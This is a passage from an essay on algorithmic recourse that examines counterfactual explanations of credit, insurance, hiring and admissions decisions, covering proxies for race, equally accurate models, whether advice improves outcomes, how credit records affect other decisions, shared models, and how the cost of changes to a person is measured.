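Only the last of these makes sense as advice. But the second method works with linear models and looks for small changes, so it is unlikely to have added late payments unless they raised the score. If they did, the model has a serious fault: it gives people higher scores for paying very late. The absurd counterfactual points to this fault, which the sensible one hides. An auditor would therefore want the absurd counterfactual, while an applicant would want the sensible one, which is a good reason to keep explanations separate from recommendations.

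### A postcode that stands in for race

Boers gives an example in which an applicant is told they were rejected because of their postcode. Postcodes are related to race, so she concludes that race was the true reason and that the explanation left it out. She may be right about the injustice, but the example conflates two questions.

Suppose a lender takes 10 points off the score of anyone who lives in a certain district, and does not record race. Half of its applicants are Black and half are white. 80 percent of the Black applicants live in the district, compared with 20 percent of the white applicants, so the average applicant loses 5 points. A Black applicant from the district loses 10, which is 5 more than average. How much of that difference is due to where she lives, and how much to her race?

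One way to find out is to change each fact and run the model again. Race is not an input, so changing it does nothing, and the postcode accounts for all 5 points. The other way is to ask how each fact changes what we should expect. If we first learn that she is Black, the expected loss rises from 5 points to 8, and learning her postcode then raises it to 10. If we learn her postcode first, the expected loss goes straight to 10 and her race adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley value does, gives

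$$\text{postcode: } \frac{2 + 5}{2} = 3.5, \qquad \text{race: } \frac{3 + 0}{2} = 1.5.$$

A 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues put this choice in its title, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* Sullivan and Kasirzadeh refer to it when they defend impossible counterfactuals, and they favour being true to the model. That seems right for a letter to the applicant, because the lender used her postcode and she can check whether it had the correct one. The second method also gives a share to anything correlated with the postcode. If most customers of a certain supermarket lived in the district, shopping there would seem to have lowered her score too.

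But a letter that describes the model accurately will never show her that the postcode is a proxy for race. She can raise the suspicion, but an auditor or a regulator has to check it by comparing groups in the lender's records. Black applicants lose 8 points on average and white applicants lose 2, a gap that can't be seen in any single refusal.

### What it would mean to change someone's race

Boers's own remedy is to account for causal relationships between features. An analyst might ask whether the applicant would have got the loan if she had been white, allowing that she might then have lived somewhere else. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that such questions often have no clear meaning.

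Kasirzadeh and Smart discuss an applicant called Nora, who earns $40,000 and is refused a mortgage. "If Nora had earned $60,000, she would have got the loan" is easy to understand. To understand "If Nora had not been Latina, she would have got the loan", we have to imagine the same woman with a different race and everything else unchanged. Whether this makes sense depends on what race is. Some philosophers deny that races exist, so there is nothing to change. Others hold that race is a product of history and power, including how other people have treated someone throughout her life, so it can't be changed while the rest of her life stays the same. Changing only Nora's race makes the most sense if race is a biological attribute, a theory Kasirzadeh and Smart reject as scientifically outdated.

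Their other objection concerns similarity. On Lewis's account, a counterfactual is true if its result holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours. The philosopher Kit Fine tested this with the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust." Most people would accept it. But a world in which the button failed would be much more like ours than one after a nuclear war, so the account seems to make the sentence false. Lewis later offered rules for ranking worlds, but Kasirzadeh and Smart find it unclear how to apply them to social categories. They doubt that causal models avoid the problem, because different people would draw different ones. They list ten kinds of choices for designers to state openly, including which theory of race they are using, whom they consulted about it, and what they lose by turning race into a variable.

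These objections apply only to some uses of race in a counterfactual. The law school test described earlier concerned only how the network used a code for race, so it didn't require a theory of who the student would have been. The objections apply when the analyst also has to say where Nora would have lived, or what she would have earned, if she had not been Latina. A causal account of the postcode requires this. The comparison of average losses avoids the problem because it concerns actual people in each group.

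### Equally accurate models

We may learn little about the applicant from even a complete account of one model if the lender could just as well have used another. Suppose a second rule predicts repayment as accurately as the first, but adds only 2 points for each year in the job and has a pass mark of 50. The applicant scores 46 and is refused again. An extra $5,000 would get the applicant approved under either rule, but an extra year in the job would be enough only under the first. Keita Kinjo, in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization*, imagines someone who needs £5,000 more income under one model and £15,000 more under another, equally accurate one.

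In 2020, Pawelczyk and his co-authors used two sets of credit data to test counterfactuals under predictive multiplicity, where models with similar error rates give different predictions for the same case. They produced counterfactuals for one model and checked whether these also led to the desired outcome under other, similarly accurate models. Counterfactuals that stayed close to real cases did so more often in almost every comparison, but they required larger changes.

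In November 2026, Jabbari measured how much harder it is to find a change that satisfies many models at once. Most of the tests covered 20 refused people in each of ten repetitions, with a limit on how much each person could change, measured in standard deviations. With a limit of 2 and 24 neural networks trained on German credit data, a change that satisfied a given network existed in 93.6 to 97.7 percent of cases, but a single change that satisfied all 24 existed for only 46 to 67 percent of people. These figures are ranges because the software could not settle some cases. With a limit of 5, Jabbari's method found a change that satisfied all 24 networks for everyone tested.

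An explanation of the deployed model can still be true under multiplicity, because the lender used one rule and the applicant failed it for the reasons that rule contains. But multiplicity undermines the inference from "the model counted this against me" to "this makes me a bad risk". If half of the equally accurate models would have approved her, part of the true reason for her refusal is that the lender happened to pick one that refused her, and a list of her features leaves that out.

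### Changing the prediction or changing the outcome

The model's prediction is a different kind of ground truth, and a change can affect the prediction without changing the outcome. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a car insurer whose model has learned that minivans are associated with lower risk. Defensive drivers tend to own minivans, which explains the association, but the insurer can't observe how defensively someone drives.

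In an invented example, half of all drivers are careful and have a 5 percent chance of making a claim each year, while the other half have a 15 percent chance. Eighty percent of the careful drivers own minivans, compared with 20 percent of the rest. Minivan owners therefore make claims at a rate of 7 percent and everyone else at 13 percent. The insurer accepts anyone whose predicted rate is 8 percent or less.

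An insurer refuses a careless driver who has no minivan and truthfully tells him that owning one would have changed the decision. If he buys one, his predicted rate falls to 7 percent and the insurer accepts him, but his real rate is still 15 percent. Researchers call the change in the decision "acceptance" and a change in the real outcome "improvement", so buying the minivan gets him acceptance without improvement.

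Suppose every refused driver does the same. Everyone then owns a minivan, and minivan owners make claims at a rate of 10 percent. When the insurer updates its model, it refuses them all, including the careful drivers who owned minivans from the start.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, propose recommending only actions that are likely to improve the outcome. Their method looks for

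$$\min_{a}\ \mathrm{cost}(a, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(Y^{\text{post}} = 1 \mid x, \mathrm{do}(a)) \ge \gamma,$$

where $x$ is the person's current features, $a$ is the action, $Y^{\text{post}}$ is the real outcome afterwards, with 1 as the good result, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the required chance of success. The causal search described earlier has the same form, but with the model's decision in place of the outcome.

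A good chance of improvement also brings a good chance of acceptance if the model's scores are accurate after the action. Suppose the average score of people who take the action is $\gamma$, and the model accepts anyone who scores above $t$. If a share $\eta$ (eta) of them are accepted, their scores are at most 1 and the others' are at most $t$, so $\gamma \le \eta + (1 - \eta)t$. Rearranging gives

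$$\eta \ge \frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $t = 0.5$, at least 90 percent will be accepted.

König and colleagues tested this on four simulated or partly simulated datasets, with 200 people in each of ten runs. In one, a model predicted programming skill from facts such as a university degree and from activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as more contributions, and almost nobody who followed them became more skilled. The new method recommended getting a degree or more experience. This took more effort but did improve people's skill, and other equally accurate models nearly always predicted the improvement too. However, the researchers gave their method the correct causal model, which a real employer would not have.

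### How advice can make a model less accurate

A recommendation that improves someone's prospects can still lead to more mistakes. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) proves this for a model that makes the best possible predictions, as long as people move only as far as the decision boundary.

Suppose a lender refuses 100 applicants who each have a 10 percent chance of repaying. About 10 of them would have repaid, so the lender makes about 10 mistakes. All 100 then follow its advice and reach the boundary, where the chance of repaying is 50 percent, and the lender accepts them. If their real chances have risen to match, about 50 default. If their real chances haven't changed, about 90 default. In an example with two bell-shaped groups, Fokkema and colleagues calculate that the overall error rate would rise from about 0.1 to 0.31 if the real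 chances rise to match, and to 0.5 if they don't change.

They tested ten kinds of classifier on three synthetic and three real datasets. One neural network had an error rate of 0.03 on a synthetic dataset without recourse and 0.26 with it. Recourse also raised the error rate in most of the results on two of the real datasets, but there were exceptions. On census data, recourse by Wachter and colleagues' method reduced one classifier's error rate from 0.15 to 0.05. Nobody in the real datasets had followed the advice, so the researchers had to use another model to estimate how people's outcomes would change.

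Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial. But their measure weights every mistake equally and leaves out improvement. In the example above, 50 people would repay after following the advice, compared with 10 before. Whether that is worth 50 defaults depends on how much a default costs the borrower and the lender. The result also depends on people stopping at the boundary. If the advice gave each of them a 95 percent chance of repaying, the lender would make only about 5 mistakes.

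They also consider a lender that expects people to follow its advice and raises its pass mark to compensate. The same people then get loans as would have without recourse. If the advice doesn't make anyone more likely to repay, some of them have gone to extra trouble for nothing. If it does, some must become safer borrowers before they get a loan, which benefits the lender.

### When many people follow the same advice

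*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) asks whether advice still works after many people have followed it and the decision maker has updated its model. It finds that advice can fail if it changes something that is only a sign of the outcome, as with the minivans. Advice can also fail if the decision or the advice depends on such a sign, even if the recommended action really causes improvement.

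The paper's example of the second problem involves an employer that looks at degrees and GitHub activity. All applicants with a degree are active on GitHub, and 55 percent of them are qualified. Among those without a degree, only the qualified 45 percent are active, and the employer rejects the rest. The rejected applicants are less able to work independently, which the employer can't observe directly. If they all get degrees, only about 18 percent of them become qualified, but they look exactly like the earlier graduates. Once they make up 20 percent of the data, only about 43 percent of people with that profile are qualified. An employer that requires at least 50 percent will then reject every graduate, including those who already had degrees.

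In simulations, the damage came from advice to change signs of the outcome rather than its causes. In one simulation, based on real data about college students' grades, the model was updated with a third of its data coming from people who had followed the advice. Acceptance then fell by nearly 80 percent for ordinary counterfactuals and for causal recourse. For the improvement-focused method, it did not fall in any setting. The researchers had deliberately made the signs easier to change than the causes, so these figures show how badly such advice can fail, not how often it does. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) reports a similar risk for credit, where people might open dummy accounts to raise their scores. It finds that lenders can reduce the incentive to do this by accounting for such responses when they build the model.

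There is a strong case, then, that a recommendation should aim at improvement, but it doesn't follow that an explanation should. If the employer tells a rejected programmer only to get a degree, he won't learn that it judged him by his GitHub activity, a basis he might have good reason to dispute. König and colleagues recognise this in their 2021 paper, where they suggest giving people a separate explanation of the model on request, while guaranteeing results only for the advice that leads to real improvement.

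### Models that people can read

If short explanations leave so much out, a lender could use a model that doesn't need them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can understand directly, such as short scoring rules or small decision trees. One of her arguments is that an explanation that perfectly matched the original model would make that model unnecessary. This argument applies most strongly to methods that replace a complicated model with a simpler approximation. A counterfactual comes from the model itself and can be perfectly accurate, but it describes the model's behaviour at only one point.

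A readable model removes several of the problems above. The applicant can work out her own score, so she has the complete reason without anyone selecting part of it for her. The lender can't hide the role of age by choosing a letter that doesn't mention it. Anyone who reads the rule would notice if it rewarded very late payments. But the Centre for Innovation article notes that the company gives away its secrets and may find such a model harder to build.

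Other problems remain even when the rule is readable, because they come from the data or from the way people respond. Anyone could read the rule of the lender that penalises a district, but the postcode in it still stands in for race. A readable rule also doesn't settle which counterfactual to mention first, or what it would mean for Nora not to be Latina.

Multiplicity also persisted when Jabbari repeated the test on German credit data with simple models. With 24 linear models and a budget of 2, the success rate fell from 92.5 percent when each model was taken singly to 57.2 percent when one change had to satisfy them all. With 12 decision trees with at most four questions each, it fell from 99.5 to 53.4 percent. On another credit dataset, with a budget of 1, requiring one change to satisfy 12 such trees widened the gap in success rates between people under 40 and older people from 6.7 to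 29.5 percentage points, with the younger group worse off.

Using a simple model does not prevent misleading advice either. In one of the 2022 tests by König and colleagues, the model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as the lender's rule does. Ordinary counterfactuals still led people to change the prediction without changing the outcome. Fokkema and colleagues found that, on one synthetic dataset, recourse raised the error rate of a logistic regression from 0.13 to 0.32 and of a decision tree from 0.09 to 0.28. A readable rule might also make gaming easier, since everyone can see which features affect the decision.

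## How far the same features count in several decisions

In the earlier example, the landlord and the lender both looked at the applicant's income, so a raise would have helped her with both. If such overlaps are rare, a lender does little harm by explaining only its own decision. But if they are common and strong, the lender's choice between two true explanations could affect other parts of her life more than it affects the loan.

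Two decisions can be linked because both organisations use the same feature, as the lender and the landlord do. They can also be linked because the outcome of one affects the other, for instance when someone can't take a job because they can't get a car loan. And many organisations may buy their data or their model from the same supplier, so a person rejected by one may be rejected by all. The best evidence on shared features concerns credit records, and most of it is American.

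### Who looks at a credit record

About half of American employers review credit reports when they hire, according to *Preemployment Credit Checks* (2024), a brief from the US Administration for Children and Families. The only available estimates come from surveys by employer and trade associations. Employers commonly run these checks for jobs that involve money or highly confidential data, so the share of jobs affected is probably well below half.

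Some states restrict employers' use of credit history. Fuchs, in *New York Is the Eleventh State to Restrict Employers’ Use of Credit History*, describes a law that took effect on 18 April 2026. Employers in New York may no longer request or use an applicant's credit history, with exceptions that include police work, jobs that require a security clearance and jobs with authority over $10,000 or more. The law also forbids credit bureaus to supply the information for jobs that aren't exempt, though the bureaus might challenge this part as conflicting with federal law.

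Most landlords use tenant screening reports, which include credit histories and scores. The CFPB's *Tenant Background Checks Market* (2022) found no independent or public evidence that these reports reliably predict how a tenant will behave. The National Consumer Law Center's *Digital Denials* (2023) surveyed lawyers, housing counsellors and other advocates for renters. Of the 153 who answered about private housing, 84 percent had seen a landlord turn someone down because of a credit score. For public housing the figure was 40 percent. Advocates mostly meet renters in difficulty, so the survey shows that such refusals are widespread but doesn't measure how often they happen.

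A rejected renter may never find out that her credit record was the reason. The few American courts to consider the question have held that a lease is not credit, so a landlord doesn't have to give her the statement of reasons that a lender would. In the same survey, 39 percent of respondents said private landlords rarely or never disclose their reasons.

Credit scores have a large effect on insurance prices. Consumer Federation of America's *Home Insurers Care More About Consumers’ Credit Score than Disaster Risk* (2025) compares otherwise identical homeowners across nearly every American postcode. Compared with someone whose score is about 820, someone with a score of about 740 pays $792 (39 percent) more a year, and someone with a score of about 630 pays nearly $2,000 more. California, Maryland and Massachusetts don't allow insurers to use credit scores to price home insurance. For car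 insurance, the federation's *Report Details Severe Credit Score Penalties in Auto Insurance* (2023) found that drivers with poor credit pay twice as much on average as those with excellent credit and the same driving record.

By these figures, a homeowner who raised her credit score from 630 to 740 would save roughly $1,200 a year on home insurance. Suppose a lender could truthfully tell her that she would qualify for a loan either by paying down her credit cards or by staying another year in her job. If paying down the cards raised her score that much and waiting left it unchanged, paying them down would also save her roughly $1,200 a year on insurance, even before she borrowed anything.

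However, different organisations look at different parts of a credit record. Ballance, Clifford and Shoag point out in *No More Credit Score* that employers typically see the report and not the score. In *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021) cite a survey that asked employers which item matters most. Depending on the type of job, 31 to 61 percent named debts in collection, and only 3 to 17 percent named bankruptcies. Paying down a credit card could therefore lower someone's insurance premium without helping their job application.

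The same fact can help with one organisation and hurt with another. Some American student-loan plans tie payments to income, so borrowers can stay up to date while paying little or nothing. Staff at the National Consumer Law Center saw at least two landlords reject tenants because they were on such plans, which had left them with large debts but tiny payments. Another borrower, a disabled woman on such a plan, had to pay nothing each month, and her loans appeared as "paid as agreed". A tenant-screening company still rated her 1 out of 10, partly because her total debt was high relative to her income.

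### What a better record does for employment

Employers look at credit records, but this doesn't show that a better record would get someone a job. Economists have tested whether it would by studying changes in the law and automatic deletions from credit files, and their results seem to conflict.

Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, used a Swedish reform that shortened the time a default stays on file to study people who had defaulted on pawnshop loans. An extra year with the default on file reduced their employment by 3 percentage points and their annual wage earnings by about $1,000. Borrowing fell by only a quarter as much, so the default record harmed these people more outside the credit market than within it.

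In *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (2019), Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found nearly the opposite in the United States. Credit bureaus there remove a bankruptcy from a person's record after seven years if the person agreed to a repayment plan (Chapter 13 of the bankruptcy code) and after ten if the person gave up assets instead (Chapter 7). The researchers compared the two groups around the seventh year, when only the Chapter 13 group's records improved. They had credit data on about 300,000 people and earnings data on 3.5 million.

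Three years after the deletion, credit card limits were $1,328 higher, compared with a previous average of $2,784. Employment hardly changed. The data rule out a rise of more than 0.4 percentage points in employment or 0.4 percent in earnings.

Dobbie and colleagues then tested whether an old bankruptcy predicts anything an employer would care about. They looked at people whose bankruptcies had recently disappeared from their files, so the researchers could see them but new lenders and employers could not. Compared with people with similar credit scores who had never filed, these people were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card within three years, against a base of 19.3 percent. But their chance of still being in the same job three years later differed by at most 0.9 points, against a base of 35.2 percent, so employers, unlike lenders, have little reason to care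 about the bankruptcy.

Dobbie and colleagues suggest that a deletion mattered much more in Sweden because fewer people there have a bad mark, which makes it a stronger signal. In 2008, 0.6 percent of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage and 0.7 percent on another loan, while about 21 percent of American households had been late with a debt payment. The Swedish marks were also more recent: they were defaults deleted after three years, while the American marks were bankruptcies deleted after seven. Deleting a bankruptcy raised the average credit score by only 9 points, from 594, and Friedberg and colleagues note that most former bankrupts still have poor records. An employer who cares about debts in collection would still see them.

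### Banning the check altogether

State bans hide the whole credit report from most employers, including recent missed payments. Using a national survey that followed households from 2008 to 2013, Friedberg and colleagues studied unemployed people who had recently been unable to meet essential expenses. After a ban, these people found jobs at a rate 28 percent higher than similar people in states without one. The increase appeared only among those looking for work that the bans covered. The researchers say this shortens an average 26-week spell of unemployment by about seven weeks. If the chance of finding work is the same every week, the gain is nearer six weeks, because 26/1.28 is about 20.

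Ballance and colleagues looked at neighbourhoods instead of individuals. Once employers could no longer check credit, employment rose by 3.7 to 7.5 percent among residents of areas where the average credit score was below 620. In areas where the average was between 630 and 650, it fell relative to other areas. In 74 million online job advertisements, employers in low-score areas began asking for degrees and experience more often. Unemployment among Black people of prime working age rose by 1 percentage point relative to the rate among white people.

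*Deleting a Signal* (Bartik and Nelson, 2025) found larger harm. The bans reduced the job-finding rate of Black job-seekers by 3 percentage points and raised involuntary separations among Black new hires by 4 points. Bartik and Nelson attribute this mainly to the other ways employers judge applicants, such as interviews, which are less accurate for Black applicants. The random error in these judgments has a standard deviation about 60 percent higher for Black applicants than for white applicants.

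A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose ability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and an interview measures it with an error whose standard deviation is 1 for white applicants and 1.6 for Black applicants. An employer who knows this should give the interview a weight of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1^2} = 0.5 \quad \text{for white applicants and} \quad \frac{1}{1 + 1.6^2} \approx 0.28 \quad \text{for Black applicants,}$$

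and rely on the group's average for the rest. An applicant who comes across as one unit better than average is then judged 0.5 units better if white and 0.28 if Black. A credit report gives the employer a second measurement, which is worth more where the first is poor. Without it, good Black applicants have more trouble standing out.

The bans may also have led to fewer jobs. In *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets*, Cortes, Glover and Tasci (2022) estimate that advertised vacancies fell by 5.5 percent in the occupations covered, compared with exempt occupations in the same counties and with the same occupations nationally.

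Most of these results are compatible, because they concern different people. Friedberg and colleagues estimate how much their finding would change total employment. If a share $s$ of workers lose their jobs each month and a share $f$ of the unemployed find one, unemployment settles at $s/(s+f)$. With the 2009 figures of $s = 0.018$ and $f = 0.17$, that is 9.6 percent. Raising $f$ by 28 percent for people in financial distress lowers their unemployment to 7.6 percent, a gain of about 2 percentage points. They make up 18 percent of the labour force, so total employment would rise by less than 0.4 points even if nobody else's employment fell. A loss of similar total size spread over the other 82 percent would cancel the gain, and would be too small for their data to detect.

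The choice of group may also explain why Dobbie and colleagues found that the bans had no effect on employment among people who had filed for bankruptcy. Friedberg and colleagues repeated that analysis and got the same result. They suggest that faster job-finding, measured week by week, may not show up in annual employment data.

For a person deciding whether to improve her credit record, the deletion studies are more relevant than the bans. Employers change what they ask of everyone when a ban hides everyone's record, but not when one person's record improves. In the deletion studies, however, the record improved because time passed, at no cost to the person. Someone who pays off a debt in collection to impress a lender spends money she may need for a deposit on a flat.

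### When one decision leads to another

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite figures from New Jersey on suspended driving licences, which show a chain of events rather than a shared feature. A suspension can lead to someone losing a job even if no employer looks at it. Of the 42 percent who reported losing their jobs, 45 percent said they could not find another. Together with the pay cuts described earlier, this means that out of every 100 people suspended, about 19 lost a job and didn't find a new one, and about 20 more moved to a job with lower pay.

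These are people's own reports, and Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give no comparison with similar drivers who kept their licences. Some of the 42 percent might have lost their jobs anyway, particularly if the trouble that led to the suspension also affected their work. In a state with poor public transport, losing a licence almost certainly makes losing a job more likely, but how much more likely is uncertain.

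People with no savings are more exposed to such chains. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a Federal Reserve survey in which 46 percent of American adults could not have covered an emergency expense of $400 without selling something or borrowing. A loan refusal that would only annoy a wealthier applicant could leave someone without savings unable to repair the car they drive to work.

Some chains are circular. *Employer Credit Checks*, by Corbae and Glover, describes an unemployed worker whose poor credit makes her unlikely to find a job, and who cannot repair her credit without one. In the paper's mathematical model of the American economy, this makes a default as costly as losing 2.3 percent of wages every month for ten years. The model assumes that people who repay their debts also tend to be more productive workers, which gives employers a reason to check credit. That assumption fits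 poorly with the finding that an old bankruptcy barely predicts how long someone stays in a job, though more recent debts might predict more.

Housing is becoming more closely tied to credit in the same way. Newer credit scores count rent payments if someone reports them to a credit bureau. The Kansas City Fed cites a survey by the credit bureau TransUnion in which 13 percent of renters had their rent reported in 2025. Industry estimates that the CFPB quoted in 2022 put the figure at around 2 percent, though the two figures may not be directly comparable. An applicant whom landlords turn away for lack of a credit record misses the chance to build one through reported rent payments.

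A person who is refused can also lose a benefit she already has. NLIHC's *Tenant Screening Practices Can Unnecessarily Prevent Voucher Holders from Renting* describes renters with government vouchers that guarantee most of the rent. These renters can lose their vouchers if landlords keep refusing them because of their credit or income.

Such chains affect which explanation is most useful because they make delay more expensive. In an earlier version of the running example, waiting a year for the loan cost the applicant $1,000 and working extra shifts cost her $2,500, so waiting was better. Suppose she wants the loan for a car that would let her take work paying $8,000 a year more. Waiting would then cost her $9,000, so she should work the extra shifts. The lender's rule and the distance between her features and an approval are the same in both cases.

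### When many organisations use the same supplier

A mistake in a shared source can affect one application after another. Three national bureaus supply most of the information in credit reports, which landlords, insurers and employers use as well as lenders. The National Consumer Law Center cites a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission, which found verified errors in the credit reports of one in five consumers. One in 20 consumers had errors serious enough that a lender might turn them down or charge them more. In one complaint to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a parent blamed such errors for forcing the family to live in hotels for 20 days a month and in their car for the other ten.

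Correcting an error in one tenant screening report doesn't always correct it in others. Hundreds of companies produce these reports, and many copy court records automatically. The CFPB cites a study of 3.6 million eviction records in which 22 percent of state cases were ambiguous or false. Urban Institute's *Opening the “Black Box” of Tenant Screening* (2025) describes how hard it is to match such records to the right person without a unique identifier. A lawyer in North Carolina told the National Consumer Law Center that a renter can get one company to fix its report and then find that the next landlord uses a different company. The renter has to deal with each company separately, even when they all took the error from the same court file.

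Organisations can share a model as well as data, which the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan call algorithmic monoculture. In 2021 they proved that two employers can make worse hires overall if both use the same algorithm, even when it is more accurate than the separate judgments it replaces. If one employer underrates a good candidate, another that judges independently may still spot her, but employers that share an algorithm will both underrate her.

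Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects one suitable applicant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject a particular suitable applicant is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. If they use the same model with the same pass mark, the chance is 1 in 10. Even if only half of the mistakes come from a shared source and the rest are independent, all five reject about 1 suitable applicant in 20.

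In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues tested how far this happens in practice. They found that models trained on the same data reliably tended to fail the same individuals. The results were mixed for models built on the same large pretrained model.

Using different models may not avoid the problem. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models, partly on a CV-screening task. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These tests don't show how many real applicants several employers have turned down for the same mistaken reason.

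A shared model also makes one explanation more useful. If five employers use the same model and pass mark, a change that meets the mark for one also meets it for the rest, so an applicant learns about five decisions even from a decision-only explanation. Finding an error in a shared file is similarly useful, as long as the correction reaches everyone who uses the file. If the employers use different models trained on similar data, all five may reject her and she may still need a different change for each.

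None of these studies measured the harm or benefit of following a particular explanation. The people studied had records that improved automatically, lived in a state that changed its law, or had lost a licence, and none was acting on a lender's letter. To measure the effect of the letter, a lender could randomly give some refused applicants an explanation about income and others one about years in the job, when both were true, and compare how the two groups were doing two years later.

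The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that one person in 20 follows the letter about years in the job to her cost and loses $10,000, so that the average loss is $500. If incomes in each group have a standard deviation of $20,000, a standard rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group as

$$16 \times \left(\frac{20{,}000}{500}\right)^2 = 25{,}600$$

for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Income would also be the easy part, since the lender would have to ask the same people about their rent, their insurance and their health.

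## Whether a decision maker can know what a change would cost a person

A lender that can't measure how its advice affects people's rent, insurance or health might still try to learn how hard each change would be for the applicant. Every recourse method already contains some guess about that difficulty. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano use an example about university admissions to show how much depends on the guess.

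Suppose a university admits anyone for whom

$$0.5 \times \frac{\text{SAT}}{1500} + 0.5 \times \frac{\text{GPA}}{3} \ge 1,$$

where SAT is an entrance exam score and GPA is the average school grade on a scale from 0 to 4. A student with an SAT of 1200 and a GPA of 3.0 gets 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the university rejects her. Either 300 more SAT points or 0.6 more on her GPA would supply the missing 0.1. To say which is easier, the university needs an exchange rate between exam points and grades.

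Venkatasubramanian and Alfano put the effort at 300 for the exam and 600 for the grades, and conclude that she should retake the exam. But they also state that 0.1 of GPA is as hard to gain as 10 SAT points. At that rate, raising her grades takes an effort of only 60, and she should work on those instead. The effort would be 600 only if 0.1 of GPA were as hard to gain as 100 SAT points.

| SAT points as hard to gain as 0.1 of GPA | Effort to raise GPA by 0.6 | Effort to raise SAT by 300 | Advice |
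|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 300 | improve grades |
| 50 | 300 | 300 | either |
| 100 | 600 | 300 | retake the exam |

The slip reverses the advice, and nobody could detect it from the admission rule or the student's file.

The right rate also differs between students, since some find exams easier than coursework. Suppose that raising a GPA by 0.1 is as hard as gaining 100 SAT points for 70 students in 100, but only 20 points for the other 30. The average is 76, which puts the effort of raising the GPA at 456, compared with 300 for retaking the exam. A university that uses the average therefore tells everyone to retake the exam, although raising the GPA would take the 30 students an effort of only 120. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano object that averages favour the majority over minorities and outliers, which is especially worrying if those groups include the people who are worst off.

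Some changes are impossible for some people. An undocumented immigrant may not be able to open a savings account, and someone whose student loan grows faster than she can repay it can't reduce her debt. Earlier research treated debt and having a savings account as features that people can change. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want panels of affected people and outside experts, not programmers, to decide which features count as changeable.

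### Distance as a measure of effort

Most recourse methods use distance as a measure of effort. *RecourseBench* does too, and its test on income data treats only sex and age as fixed.

Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima tested this assumption on 362 people in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024). Whether people accepted a recommendation did not correlate with its distance. They were most willing to act on the nearest recommendations, but distance made no difference among the rest.

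Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked 20 online workers to imagine that a lender had refused them and to choose between two ways of getting the loan. One option was nearer by unweighted distance, and the other was easier according to weights the researchers had set for how hard each feature is to change. The workers chose the nearer option 64 percent of the time, so the researchers' weights predicted their choices less well than guessing at random would have. One worker preferred moving from the private sector to a government job over asking for a smaller loan, although the weights rated the job change as harder.

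### Asking people

Choudhury and colleagues then estimated each person's weights separately. They used a method that Rawal and Lakkaraju proposed in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (2024) but had tested only in simulation. It relies on the fact that people find it easier to compare two changes than to put a number on either. Each feature $i$ gets a score $\beta_i$ (beta), and the chance that a person would rather change feature $i$ than feature $j$ is

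$$\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn choices into scores. The cost weight of feature $i$ is $-\beta_i$. If someone chooses to change her income rather than her job in three out of four comparisons, the two scores differ by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

The person's choices determine only the differences between the weights, so the analyst has to set their overall level by convention, and this can change the advice. Suppose income has a weight of 1 and years in the job a weight of 2. One option changes income by 0.5 of its range, and another changes years by 0.3 of theirs. The costs are 0.5 and 0.6, so the income option has the lower cost. Adding 1 to both weights fits the person's choices equally well, but the costs become 1.0 and 0.9, so the years option now has the lower cost.

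In the main study, 41 people each took part in two video interviews of about an hour. In the first, they chose between two options in each of 25 imagined loan refusals, and the researchers used these choices to estimate each person's weights. In the second, they compared options that were nearest by plain distance with options that were least burdensome by their own weights. They chose the least burdensome options 80 percent of the time.

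Many participants also had limits. One said that raising their income by more than 20 percent would mean changing jobs. A single weight can't express this, because it treats every additional percent as equally difficult. A model that combined limits with weights correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices, or 84 percent. But the researchers had built it from the same interviews, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 93 percent.

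The researchers recruited participants through university mailing lists, personal contacts and social media, and the loans were imaginary. They did not measure how the changes would have affected the rest of the participants' lives.

Two hours of interviews for every refused applicant would also be expensive. *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, 2026) compared popular cost functions on four measures of whether they behave as a meaningful distance should. None of the measures concerns spillovers. Methods based on the Bradley–Terry model did best, but only when they were scaled up by using language models in place of human labellers. A language model may well predict correctly that most people find it harder to change jobs than to cancel a credit card, but without information about the particular applicant, it can only improve the estimate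 for an average person.

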